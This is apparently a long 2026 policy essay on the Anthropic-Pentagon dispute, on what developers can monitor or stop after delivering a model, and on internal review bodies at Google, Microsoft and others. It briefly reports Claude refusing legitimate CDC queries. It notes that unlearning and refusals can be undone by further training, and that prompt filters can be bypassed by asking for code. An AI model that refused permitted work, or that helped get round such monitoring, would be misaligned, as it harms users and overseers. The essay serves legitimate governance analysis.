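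Lin had concluded much less from what seem to be the same incidents. The refusals she described occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about an operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

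The majority was right that a developer can influence a model through training even if it has no access to the delivered copy, but this is true of every developer. OpenAI says that it itself runs the safeguards on its classified models, which would give it more control after delivery than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the ability to control a model is the danger, OpenAI's arrangement looks riskier. The Pentagon's argument must therefore have depended on Anthropic's willingness to enforce limits, and thus to some extent on its motives.

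The judges also disagreed with Lin about speech. They accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements but saw "no causal connection" between those statements and the designation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. In the judges' view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that he considered essential.

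The different wording of the statutes cannot explain this conflict, because both courts applied the same First Amendment to the same events. The timing gives the D.C. Circuit some support, since Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Michael's memorandum lists the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation, which is hard to reconcile with "no causal connection". The government also told Lin that the risk of secret changes existed whatever the contract said. She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the terms. The refusal and the criticism probably both played a part. The legal question is whether Hegseth would have gone as far without the criticism, and Lin's evidence on that is more specific than the D.C. Circuit's.

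The D.C. Circuit treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, according to Mondaq. Anthropic received prompt notice and could object afterwards, although its objections changed nothing. The majority also cited urgency, as the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of the government make the same argument about democratic accountability as NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the "competing risks". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what the model will do.

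A commander might depend on a model to sort reports of incoming missiles. If the model misclassified the task as prohibited and refused it, the delay could kill people even though nobody at the developer intended it. This danger does not depend on remote access, so it remains even though the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in operations. In a court declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Amodei has said that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. Both accounts can be true. A developer has no say under a fixed ban once fighting begins, but if it grants exceptions by telephone, it could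 have one at a critical moment in the fighting. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policies.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, developed the government's concern into a general theory. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six things:

- which of a model's outputs may inform which military actions
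- how tasks are divided among models and reviewers
- which version of a model is running
- when a model refuses or passes a case to a human
- the logs and other records of what happened
- final approval of any action

A supplier can weaken this control without hostile intent by building in refusals, updating the model, threatening to withdraw it or keeping its inner workings secret. Officers may also gradually adapt their ideas of what is acceptable to fit what the dominant model will do. Wei and Shu conclude that a human in the loop is not enough if the supplier has already determined which options that human sees.

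They recommend that the state build its own layer of software around commercial models. This layer would assign tasks, check outputs, record decisions and require human approval, so the state could swap one model for another without changing its rules. They have not tested this design. It would protect against a sudden refusal better than blacklisting a supplier does, because the commander in the missile example could switch to a second model. But the state would own the rules and the logs, so unless it gave outsiders access, the design would replace the developer's limits with unsupervised government control.

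Anthropic first argued from its knowledge of its own models. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. A developer does know things about its model that a customer may miss, and the argument is convincing for autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill and current models still make mistakes. It is weaker for surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective and, to most critics, more worrying.

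On surveillance, Anthropic relied more on the claim that the law has not kept up with AI. Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Rosen agrees that the law has significant gaps, and notes that the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive rather than a statute. She does not think company policies can fill these gaps. Such policies also reflect the priorities of the company that wrote them. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

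Anthropic's supporters also argue that a seller may decline to sell. Former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and several trade associations filed briefs on its side in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists only one brief there for the government, which Thayer filed. Thayer also accepts the right to decline, so the disagreement is narrower than the public argument suggests. It concerns whether a company can sell to the military and keep some limits, and what the government may do to a company that insists on them. Hegseth went further than Thayer by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced Anthropic to sell.

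The government has the better case on who should make military decisions, and Anthropic has the better case on whether a refusal justified such broad penalties. Neither argument provides for independent review of how the military uses a model. The customer decides for itself what is lawful if the government wins, and a company with its own commercial interests decides what to permit if Anthropic wins.

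### What a refusal can still achieve

Both courts leave the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of other companies' military contracts, so a developer that refuses the terms can lose sales made through those companies as well as its own contract.

The exclusion is much narrower than what Hegseth described in his post on X. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the measures under § 3252, and an order under § 4713 applies contract by contract, according to Mondaq. If a contracting officer adds the order to an engineering firm's contract, the firm cannot use Claude to write its reports for the Pentagon. It could still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, but might have to show that it kept the two separate. As of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according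 to Steptoe.

Companies may still avoid a designated developer to save themselves trouble. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also asks how broadly the government could apply the new definition. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to cut off a customer for not paying its bills. Either could arguably "deny" the government a service.

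A developer can still keep its own model out of a use it objects to if it refuses before delivery and accepts the loss of business, but it cannot prevent the use if a competitor agrees to the terms. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other models in only about six months, and each additional supplier makes it easier to replace the next developer that refuses. It would be harder to replace several developers that refused the same use, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives each of them a strong reason not to join such a refusal.

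On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal Lin's decision, but there appears to be no public record of an appeal or a settlement. A victory would let Anthropic compete again for work under other companies' Pentagon contracts, but the Pentagon could still insist on "all lawful purposes" in its own contracts.

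## What a developer can see and stop after delivery

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over two limits that it had no technical means of enforcing after delivering the model. Tillipman argues that enforcement depends less on the contract than on the technical controls a developer keeps after deployment. Those controls depend mainly on where the model runs.

### Three places to run a model

Suppose a military analyst uses a mapping product that an integrator has built around a frontier model. The analyst selects 40 vehicles and clicks "prioritise". The integrator's software then sends the model a prompt containing the vehicles' positions and speeds and an instruction to rank them.

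If the model runs in the developer's own cloud, the developer receives the prompts and can store them, check them automatically, tighten a filter the same day or close the account, unless the contract forbids it. Even with complete records, the developer may not know how the model's output will be used. The prompt comes from the integrator's account, and nothing in it shows whether the model's ranking will go to a traffic planner or to a unit preparing an airstrike.

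The customer can instead run the model on machines in its own building and keep a network connection to the developer. The full records may stay on site, while the developer receives alerts or usage counts. The developer can still send new filters or shut the service down remotely. The customer can cut the connection, but the developer would notice.

The developer receives nothing from a model running on an air-gapped network. The customer holds whatever records exist and installs any updates itself. The developer can withhold the next version, but the existing copy keeps working, and a customer with the weights may be able to train away the model's remaining refusals.

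| | Developer's own cloud | Customer's site with a connection | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the usage records? | The developer, unless the contract forbids it | The customer; the developer gets what the connection sends | The customer alone |
| Who can change the safeguards? | The developer, at any time | The developer, while the connection lasts | The customer, which must install any change |
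| Can the developer suspend service? | Yes, almost at once | Yes, while the connection lasts | No, it can only withhold new versions |
| What can an integrator hide? | Who the user is and what the answer is for | The same, plus any records it keeps on the site | Everything it does not choose to share |

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, came close to the last column, although it reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, automatic detection that can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov had only a limited form of detection. This detection gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The court described the usage policy for military work as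 "a purely contractual limit".

According to AIChief, a sworn declaration for Anthropic also states that the Pentagon had to approve and install any change to the model. In a filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court that the department could also test models before deploying them. All this makes it easier to believe Amodei's statement that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

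The risk scores may still be useful to a government investigator, who could ask for them if the Pentagon or a partner kept them, though a score without its prompt would reveal little.

### Turner's three tiers

Alex Turner, who opposed Google's Pentagon deal and has since left Google DeepMind, has proposed rules that tie each use to a place. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) addresses an unnamed company, but he drafted it with Google's cloud and legal departments in mind. Its two standards are that a human must exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force, and that the company's AI must not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody has specific grounds to investigate.

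Tier 1 is the company's own cloud, and Tier 2 is a customer's site with a maintained connection. A customer may use either for work related to the two standards, such as software that suggests targets to a human, provided the work complies with them. In both tiers the company monitors continuously, controls the safeguards and can suspend service. For Tier 2 the contract must also guarantee the connection and access for the company's staff.

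The company must be able to cut off a user within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe the user has violated a standard. If the customer obstructs monitoring, staff access or audits, the company must suspend service within 15 days unless the customer restores enough access. Without the 15-day rule, a customer could avoid the 72-hour rule by keeping the company from finding such grounds.

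Turner allows the company to loosen refusals and output filters when a customer has a legitimate operational need, but not to weaken usage records, detection tools or means of suspension without the approval of an internal review body. These priorities are sensible because someone can later examine what a customer did with a loosened filter only if the records exist.

Tier 3 covers air-gapped networks, where none of these controls work. Turner therefore limits this tier to uses that involve neither force nor surveillance, such as translation, logistics, transcription and predicting when equipment will need repair. The company would supply a narrow model for the approved task under a 12-month licence, and would renew it only if the customer had stayed within the approved category.

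The licence is probably the weakest part of the design. Turner doesn't explain how the company would learn what a customer had done on a network the company cannot see. Once the licence expires, further use breaches the contract, but the software keeps running unless it contains an expiry mechanism, which a customer that holds the weights could probably bypass.

Some of the approved tasks are also riskier than they look. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a foreign policy institute, describes a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Because such people are rare, the agency has to save them for its most important targets. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit, and listening to one more person takes almost no extra effort. A model would therefore be very useful for mass surveillance even if the developer had removed every ability except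 translation. Turner's rules forbid that use in Tier 3, but the developer could not detect it.

### Removing abilities from a model

Tier 3 also depends on a developer being able to remove unwanted abilities from a model before delivery. Turner mentions "unlearning", further training that makes a model perform badly on chosen tasks, and "ablation", which disables the parts of the model that the unwanted ability depends on. The developer could also use distillation, which means training a new, usually smaller model to imitate the original on the permitted task.

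Recent research supports this assumption only in part. Researchers have often restored supposedly removed abilities with modest further training, which suggests that many unlearning methods suppress an ability without deleting it. Removal tends to last longer when the developer keeps the unwanted material out of the training data or trains a new model for the narrow task. Most of this work concerns dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. Profiling people relies more on general skills like comparing records and summarising text, which are harder to separate from legitimate office work.

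Turner would judge removal by whether restoring the ability would cost the customer more than it is worth, given that the customer could get a general-purpose model elsewhere. He does not claim that removal is permanent. Researchers on the review body would repeat the assessment at each renewal and could demand more removal if recovery techniques had improved.

The Pentagon would probably pass this test easily. It already has general-purpose models from several companies on its classified networks and has signed up suppliers of open-source models, so it has little reason to rebuild a translation model into a targeting tool. The test therefore does more to keep one company's model out of a prohibited use than to prevent that use.

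### What OpenAI and Google keep

OpenAI's classified agreement gives it much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, at least by OpenAI's account. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud and involves cleared staff. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and won't supply models without safety training. It can also update its classifiers, the programs that label requests as acceptable or suspicious, and says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

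On paper, OpenAI's cloud-only deployment resembles Turner's first or second tier. But the announcement leaves open whether the cloud is OpenAI's own, who stores the prompts, and whether OpenAI's cleared staff may read them. Anthropic also had cleared staff but could not see what users typed.

If a security office pasted the locations of a million American phones into the model, a classifier might well flag it. But the office could ask the model to write a program that sorts location records, and run it on the office's own computers. OpenAI would then see an ordinary coding request, without the records. No filter on prompts and answers can reliably detect this kind of use, wherever the model runs.

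OpenAI argues that its arrangement also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning hardware in the field. The argument is convincing for a drone that has to fly without a connection, and a Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow for such a drone. The argument is weaker for a system in which a model in a data centre chooses targets and sends them to weapons over a network.

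OpenAI's control also depends on the government's willingness to accept its safeguards. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". She takes this to mean that the government tolerates the safeguards but is not bound by them.

Google, by contrast, has reportedly promised to adjust its safeguards on request. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such duty in OpenAI's terms, but noted that OpenAI had published less of its contract. The wording 9to5Google reported covers "AI safety settings and filters" but does not mention monitoring. If Google kept full usage records, it could find out later what the looser filters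 had allowed, but nothing reported about the deal suggests that it does.

### Military-tuned models

Developers may also supply armed forces with models that differ from the public ones. Vincent describes the models on the Pentagon's networks as "military-tuned" but does not explain the difference. Tuning could mean looser filters, different standing instructions or further training that changes the weights.

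Tuning a model for a government customer can be reasonable. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial Claude, and a health agency has legitimate questions about dangerous diseases.

The method of tuning determines whether the developer can reverse it. A developer can immediately restore a filter or switch back to the ordinary model in its own cloud. But it cannot recall a model it has trained to refuse less once it has delivered the weights to an air-gapped network.

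### Claude in Venezuela

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that Cuba and Venezuela said killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), two people with knowledge of the situation said the military had used Claude during the raid, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done, though the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in the raid.

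The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. People cited by the newspaper said that after the Maduro raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.

A senior administration official gave a more hostile version in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official said an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, also reported that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval.

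Anthropic denied the official's account, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Hegseth raised the matter when he met Amodei on 24 February, and Amodei also denied that Anthropic had voiced any concerns to Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

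The accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an Anthropic employee could have meant the question as routine technical follow-up and the person at Palantir could have heard it as a complaint. Judge Lin later described an Anthropic executive asking a software supplier about an operation, which supports the claim that someone asked. The tone is still in dispute, and so is whether the question was how the military had used Claude or whether it had used Claude at all. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on a more serious claim, that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. It is unclear whether that refers to Venezuela.

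No published account suggests that Anthropic learned of the use from its own systems. If it knew before the press did, it probably heard from Palantir after the raid. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. Anthropic had no direct view of how the military used Claude, so that confidence must have rested largely on what Palantir and the Pentagon told it.

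The reported question led the Pentagon to review its relationship with Anthropic. The official told Axios that the question had "caused real concerns across the Department of War". A developer with no access to the records has to rely on its partners and customers to learn how its model was used, and after this episode other developers may decide not to ask.

### Secrecy and interruption

Armed forces have good reasons to keep developers away from their usage records. A prompt can name a target or an informant. A sudden rise in the number of prompts from one command could reveal that it is preparing an operation. Every engineer who can read the records is another person whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. In the Anthropic case, the government argued that the company's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk. Anthropic answered that its personnel go through the government's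 own security clearance process, AIChief reports.

Security clearances and careful design could meet much of this objection. The full records could stay on the customer's network, where a few cleared employees of the developer would read them, and only alerts would leave the site. Turner proposes that the company refuse any contract whose secrecy rules would prevent it from monitoring and suspending the service, though a customer that objected could buy from a competitor.

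The other objection is that a developer might cut off or weaken a model while soldiers depend on it. Government lawyers wrote that the Pentagon does not have to accept the risk that critical systems "will be jeopardized at pivotal moments", according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). One of them, Eric Hamilton, told the California court of a fear that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The senior official who spoke to Axios also said it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block them.

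Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and the government later dropped its claim about remote access. Anthropic's answer should reassure a commander who worries about losing the model during a battle. It also means that Anthropic could not have stopped the military from using Claude for something its policy prohibited.

Turner addresses interruption in a footnote, which requires the company to always have the technical ability to suspend service within 72 hours but leaves the decision to its chief scientist and chief executive. If an immediate suspension would endanger personnel, they can block particular functions or uses while they investigate. This compromise is reasonable for a campaign that lasts months, but a raid may be over in hours, long before anyone at the company has grounds to act.

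Cutting off one model is also less dangerous when others are available. By September 2026, Maven users had both ChatGPT and Grok, so they could have switched if either developer had suspended its service. But if a developer suspended a user's access for a prohibited use, that user could switch just as easily.

Turner's terms would also be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum against letting companies disable AI systems that national security agencies depend on. The terms would let a developer suspend service within 72 hours, so a contract that used them would probably need one of the memorandum's one-year exceptions.

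## Review bodies inside the developer

Usage records and suspension powers are useful only if someone at the developer decides to use them. The executives who make that decision are usually also responsible for sales, so some employees have asked for an internal review body with less to gain from a contract. Google has the longest public record of this debate, including two staff revolts and a detailed proposal for such a body.

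### Google's promises

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that Google's 2014 agreement to buy the laboratory barred military and intelligence use of its technology. Google made its own public commitment only in 2018, after employees revolted over Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to The Next Web. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

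Google then published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Later that year it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

The principles did not settle what Google's cloud customers could do. On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter about cloud contracts that gave armed forces access to its technology. One of these contracts was Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that the signatories wanted Google to cut off military users and create a governance body to keep future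 ones out. Google told Time magazine that it complied with its principles and that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive military work. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, one signatory called the company's statement "so specifically unspecific" that nobody could tell what it meant.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of excluded uses. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The test under the new principles is whether the likely benefits of a project substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. An employee could check a contract against the old list and say that it broke a rule. That is much harder with a balancing test, especially if the company does not know what the customer will do with the model.

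Hassabis has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner. In a farewell message to colleagues, Turner asked how he could rely on the company's careful oversight if he could not trust a claim so easy to check. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* relays the message, which Business Insider saw.

Google's internal review still stopped at least one project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that on 11 February 2026 Google left a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been successful. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg saw link the decision to an ethics review. Anthropic had entered the same contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During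 Pentagon Feud* (2026), so two companies that both profess concern about autonomous weapons set different limits. Google's reviewers had an easy task in one respect, because they could tell from the contest's purpose what the technology was for.

### The April agreement and Turner's account

Reviewers had no such help with the Pentagon's request for classified access. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). eWeek reports that the agreement amended a contract worth up to $200 million that Google had won the year before, extending it to "any lawful government purpose".

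Turner had spent about two months trying to prevent this. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal proposing contract terms and an internal review body. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had publicly supported Anthropic in court, and hoped Dean would threaten to leave. He also sent the proposal to Hassabis. He learned of the signing from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and left the company on 9 June.

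Turner is the only source for much of this. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. He also says that Hassabis passed his proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment, and that experts in military and surveillance law, whom he does not name, praised it. His belief that Dean never threatened to resign is a guess based on the weakness of the final terms, which could have been weak even if Dean had made the threat.

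The anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan corroborated part of the account, saying that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating the deal or had signed it. Turner did not gain a better job by leaving. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay in July, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

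Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas. In October, after more resignations, it told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes checking them against its usage policies and AI principles (quoted in Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). The April agreement may well have gone through this process, but Google did not explain in the statement how reviewers could weigh the benefits and risks of uses that the contract does not specify.

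### Turner's Review Body

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which began as a proposal that Turner sent to Hassabis, calls for a Defense AI Review Body with seven members. Four would come from AI research or development, and two from teams that work on defence or public sector business. The seventh would come from outside AI research and engineering, and might be a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict, for example. This member could still be an employee.

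The company's chief scientist appoints all seven members and can remove any of them by giving the others a written explanation. The body would therefore not provide external oversight, even if its members acted independently.

The members check contracts against Turner's two standards, which require human control of force and prohibit untargeted profiling. Human control means that a person must form an independent judgement about each attack. An approval does not count if the system produces recommendations faster than anyone can properly evaluate them. Automatic defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

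Under the profiling standard, bought data counts as bulk data, and drawing up a list of people from it counts as profiling. A judge must also approve the analysis for anyone in the United States. The search of a million phones for 400 suspicious owners would clearly violate this standard. The rules are looser abroad. In areas of active fighting, an authorised military operation may use AI to identify unknown people, as long as a human controls any later use of force.

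The body's findings are advisory. Its members can find a contract non-compliant, but the chief scientist or the chief executive can still sign it. The members can make binding decisions only about usage records and suspension tools.

All employees in the units that build or support the covered AI receive an annual report on the number of overrides, whether the chief scientist or the chief executive made each one, and whether the body still disagreed. The report does not name the contract or give reasons. An employee who works on a particular deployment can ask for its status. If leaders have overridden a finding there, the employee learns this within ten business days and can then refuse to continue the work. This is probably the strongest provision in the design, because an executive who overrides a finding risks losing the engineers the project needs.

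The company can dissolve the body after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. The same notice applies if it cuts the body's budget or leaves seats empty for more than 30 days. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from weakening the body as quietly as, in his view, Google had weakened its 2018 principles. But Google announced the removal of the weapons pledge in a public blog post, and the change stood even though some employees objected, so a month's notice helps only if somebody has enough influence to use it.

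Events at Google later showed why the design needs a plan for succession. In August 2026, Dean left to found a start-up, and Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, and no public evidence links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Had Google adopted the proposal in the spring, the executive at its centre would have left within months. Turner provides for such a departure by transferring the chief scientist's powers, including the power to appoint members, to the body's chair. The body would then largely choose its own members, though the chief executive could still overrule it.

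### A targeting contract under review

Suppose a military command wants a model that ranks vehicles as airstrike targets, 40 at a time, with an analyst approving each target. A researcher on the Review Body decides that the contract may affect human control over the use of force, so the review must take place before anyone signs it.

The review period starts when the body confirms that it has complete documents, and its members decide what counts as complete. A customer therefore can't use up the period by withholding documents. The members have ten business days to issue a finding and can add up to ten more by issuing a written hold. If they issue no finding by the deadline, the contract may proceed.

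During the review, they learn that the analyst will have ten minutes for all 40 vehicles, or 15 seconds each. Turner does not allow a finding based on review time alone, so they also look at what the analyst sees on the screen and how hard the decisions are. On day 20 they conclude that nobody could form an independent judgement under these conditions.

They must report the finding to the chief scientist by day 22. The chief scientist has until day 24 to proceed with the contract or refer the finding to the chief executive, who has no deadline. An executive who wants to proceed must explain the decision in writing, but the text is ambiguous about when. Turner makes the company wait for this explanation before signing a new contract, but his general rules give leaders 30 days to write it. The best reading is that the 30 days apply to contracts already in force. Even under that reading, the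 chief scientist could write a one-page explanation on day 24 and let the company sign the same day.

If most members remain unconvinced, they can record their disagreement, and the override appears in the next annual report, which could be almost a year away. A larger majority can send the finding to a committee of the company's board within ten business days. The committee may ask for a briefing but does not have to act.

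The members would also disagree over evidence that most of them had not seen. Only two or three need a top-level security clearance. They would read the classified details and give the rest an unclassified summary. If the others doubted the summary, a majority could ask a cleared person from outside the company to write a second one.

Twenty-four business days is a modest delay for a weapons project, but Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. A customer in such a hurry would probably go to another developer. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the terms he proposed. He thinks Google should then have declined, and that several companies might have refused together if Google had shown its independence earlier.

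### Counting the votes

Six of the seven members must agree to send a surveillance finding to the board, but only five must agree to send a finding on the use of force. Any two members can therefore block a surveillance finding, and the two from the public sector side have the clearest career interest in doing so. They would need a third member to block a finding on the use of force.

Turner tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring public sector members to step aside when their own team or reporting chain originated, negotiated or manages the contract. But if both public sector members step aside, only five members remain. Read literally, the "at least 6 of 7" requirement then can't be met even if all five agree, so the finding can't reach the board.

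On a more generous reading, the thresholds are shares of the members who take part. The table gives the votes needed under each reading. The body can issue findings with as few as four members.

| Members taking part | Surveillance, literal reading | Force, literal reading | Surveillance, as a share | Force, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | Impossible | 5 | 5 | 4 |
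| 4 | Impossible | Impossible | 4 | 3 |

Even if the 6-of-7 threshold is applied as a share of the members taking part, it requires unanimity whenever anyone steps aside. With five members left, one dissenting vote could stop a surveillance finding. A simpler rule would require two thirds of the members taking part for both standards, or five votes out of seven and four out of five. The two public sector members could then no longer block anything by themselves.

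The flaw does not ruin the design, because an ordinary majority is enough to put an override on record. Turner also says he included the route to the board as something he could give up in negotiations. But without that route, the annual count would be the only way for anyone above the chief executive to learn of an override.

### Would the records stay secret?

Turner offers the company a legal benefit in return. A non-voting representative of the company's general counsel (its chief lawyer) would attend all of the body's deliberations. According to Turner, this would make the deliberations, working papers and findings privileged, so people suing the company could not obtain them. The company could still choose to show them to a court as evidence that it had taken care.

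American courts protect communications made to obtain or give legal advice, so a lawyer's presence alone does not make a meeting privileged. Turner could cite a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision about the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, which had investigated suspected fraud under its own code of conduct. The court protected the records because legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Google has its headquarters, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose, which is a harder test to meet for a body that mainly judges ethics and engineering.

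Turner's own text would also help a plaintiff. To keep the government from classifying the members' unclassified summaries, he describes them as employees' professional judgements about whether products meet the company's standards. That sounds like quality control, and if that is the body's main work, a court may well refuse to protect the work as legal advice.

Privilege would not cover the underlying facts. A plaintiff could still ask for the contract, the usage records and how long the analyst had for each vehicle, unless secrecy rules prevented it. Showing a court only the favourable reviews is also risky, because under the federal rules of evidence a party that deliberately discloses some privileged material may have to disclose more on the same subject if fairness requires it. A company that produced three favourable reviews to prove its diligence might also have to hand over an unfavourable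 one it had overridden.

The claim that all the records would be privileged is therefore too strong, though some probably would be. Any privilege that applied would make outside checking harder. The most revealing document is the executive's written reason for ignoring a finding, which Turner lists among the records that staff never see.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft restricted a military customer after a review in 2025. It had first looked into the Israeli military's use of its products earlier that year, and announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

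On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Its other work for Israel continued. The reviewers had not read the unit's data, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't. They relied on the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

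Microsoft's action shows that a company can restrict a military customer without reading its data, at least when the use requires enormous amounts of storage. The records would have revealed much less about a few hundred prompts to a language model. The review also depended on journalists and their sources, since Microsoft had examined the same customer months earlier and found nothing. The announcement came 50 days after the article, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands by then.

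Smith could also cite Microsoft's terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. If a review at Google found the same use on the Pentagon's classified networks, it would have no comparable rule to apply if the surveillance was lawful.

### Boards and trusts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual governing bodies, but neither company designed them to review government contracts. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, and they choose their own successors. A large enough majority of the stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

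The trust could therefore replace directors who approved a contract it disliked, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop a single deal. The trust's published powers do not include approving or rejecting contracts. Accounts of Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 describe decisions by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and do not appear to mention a vote by the trustees. Anthropic also has an advisory council on national security, which it created mainly to help it work with the government. The council's members include former senators and defence officials.

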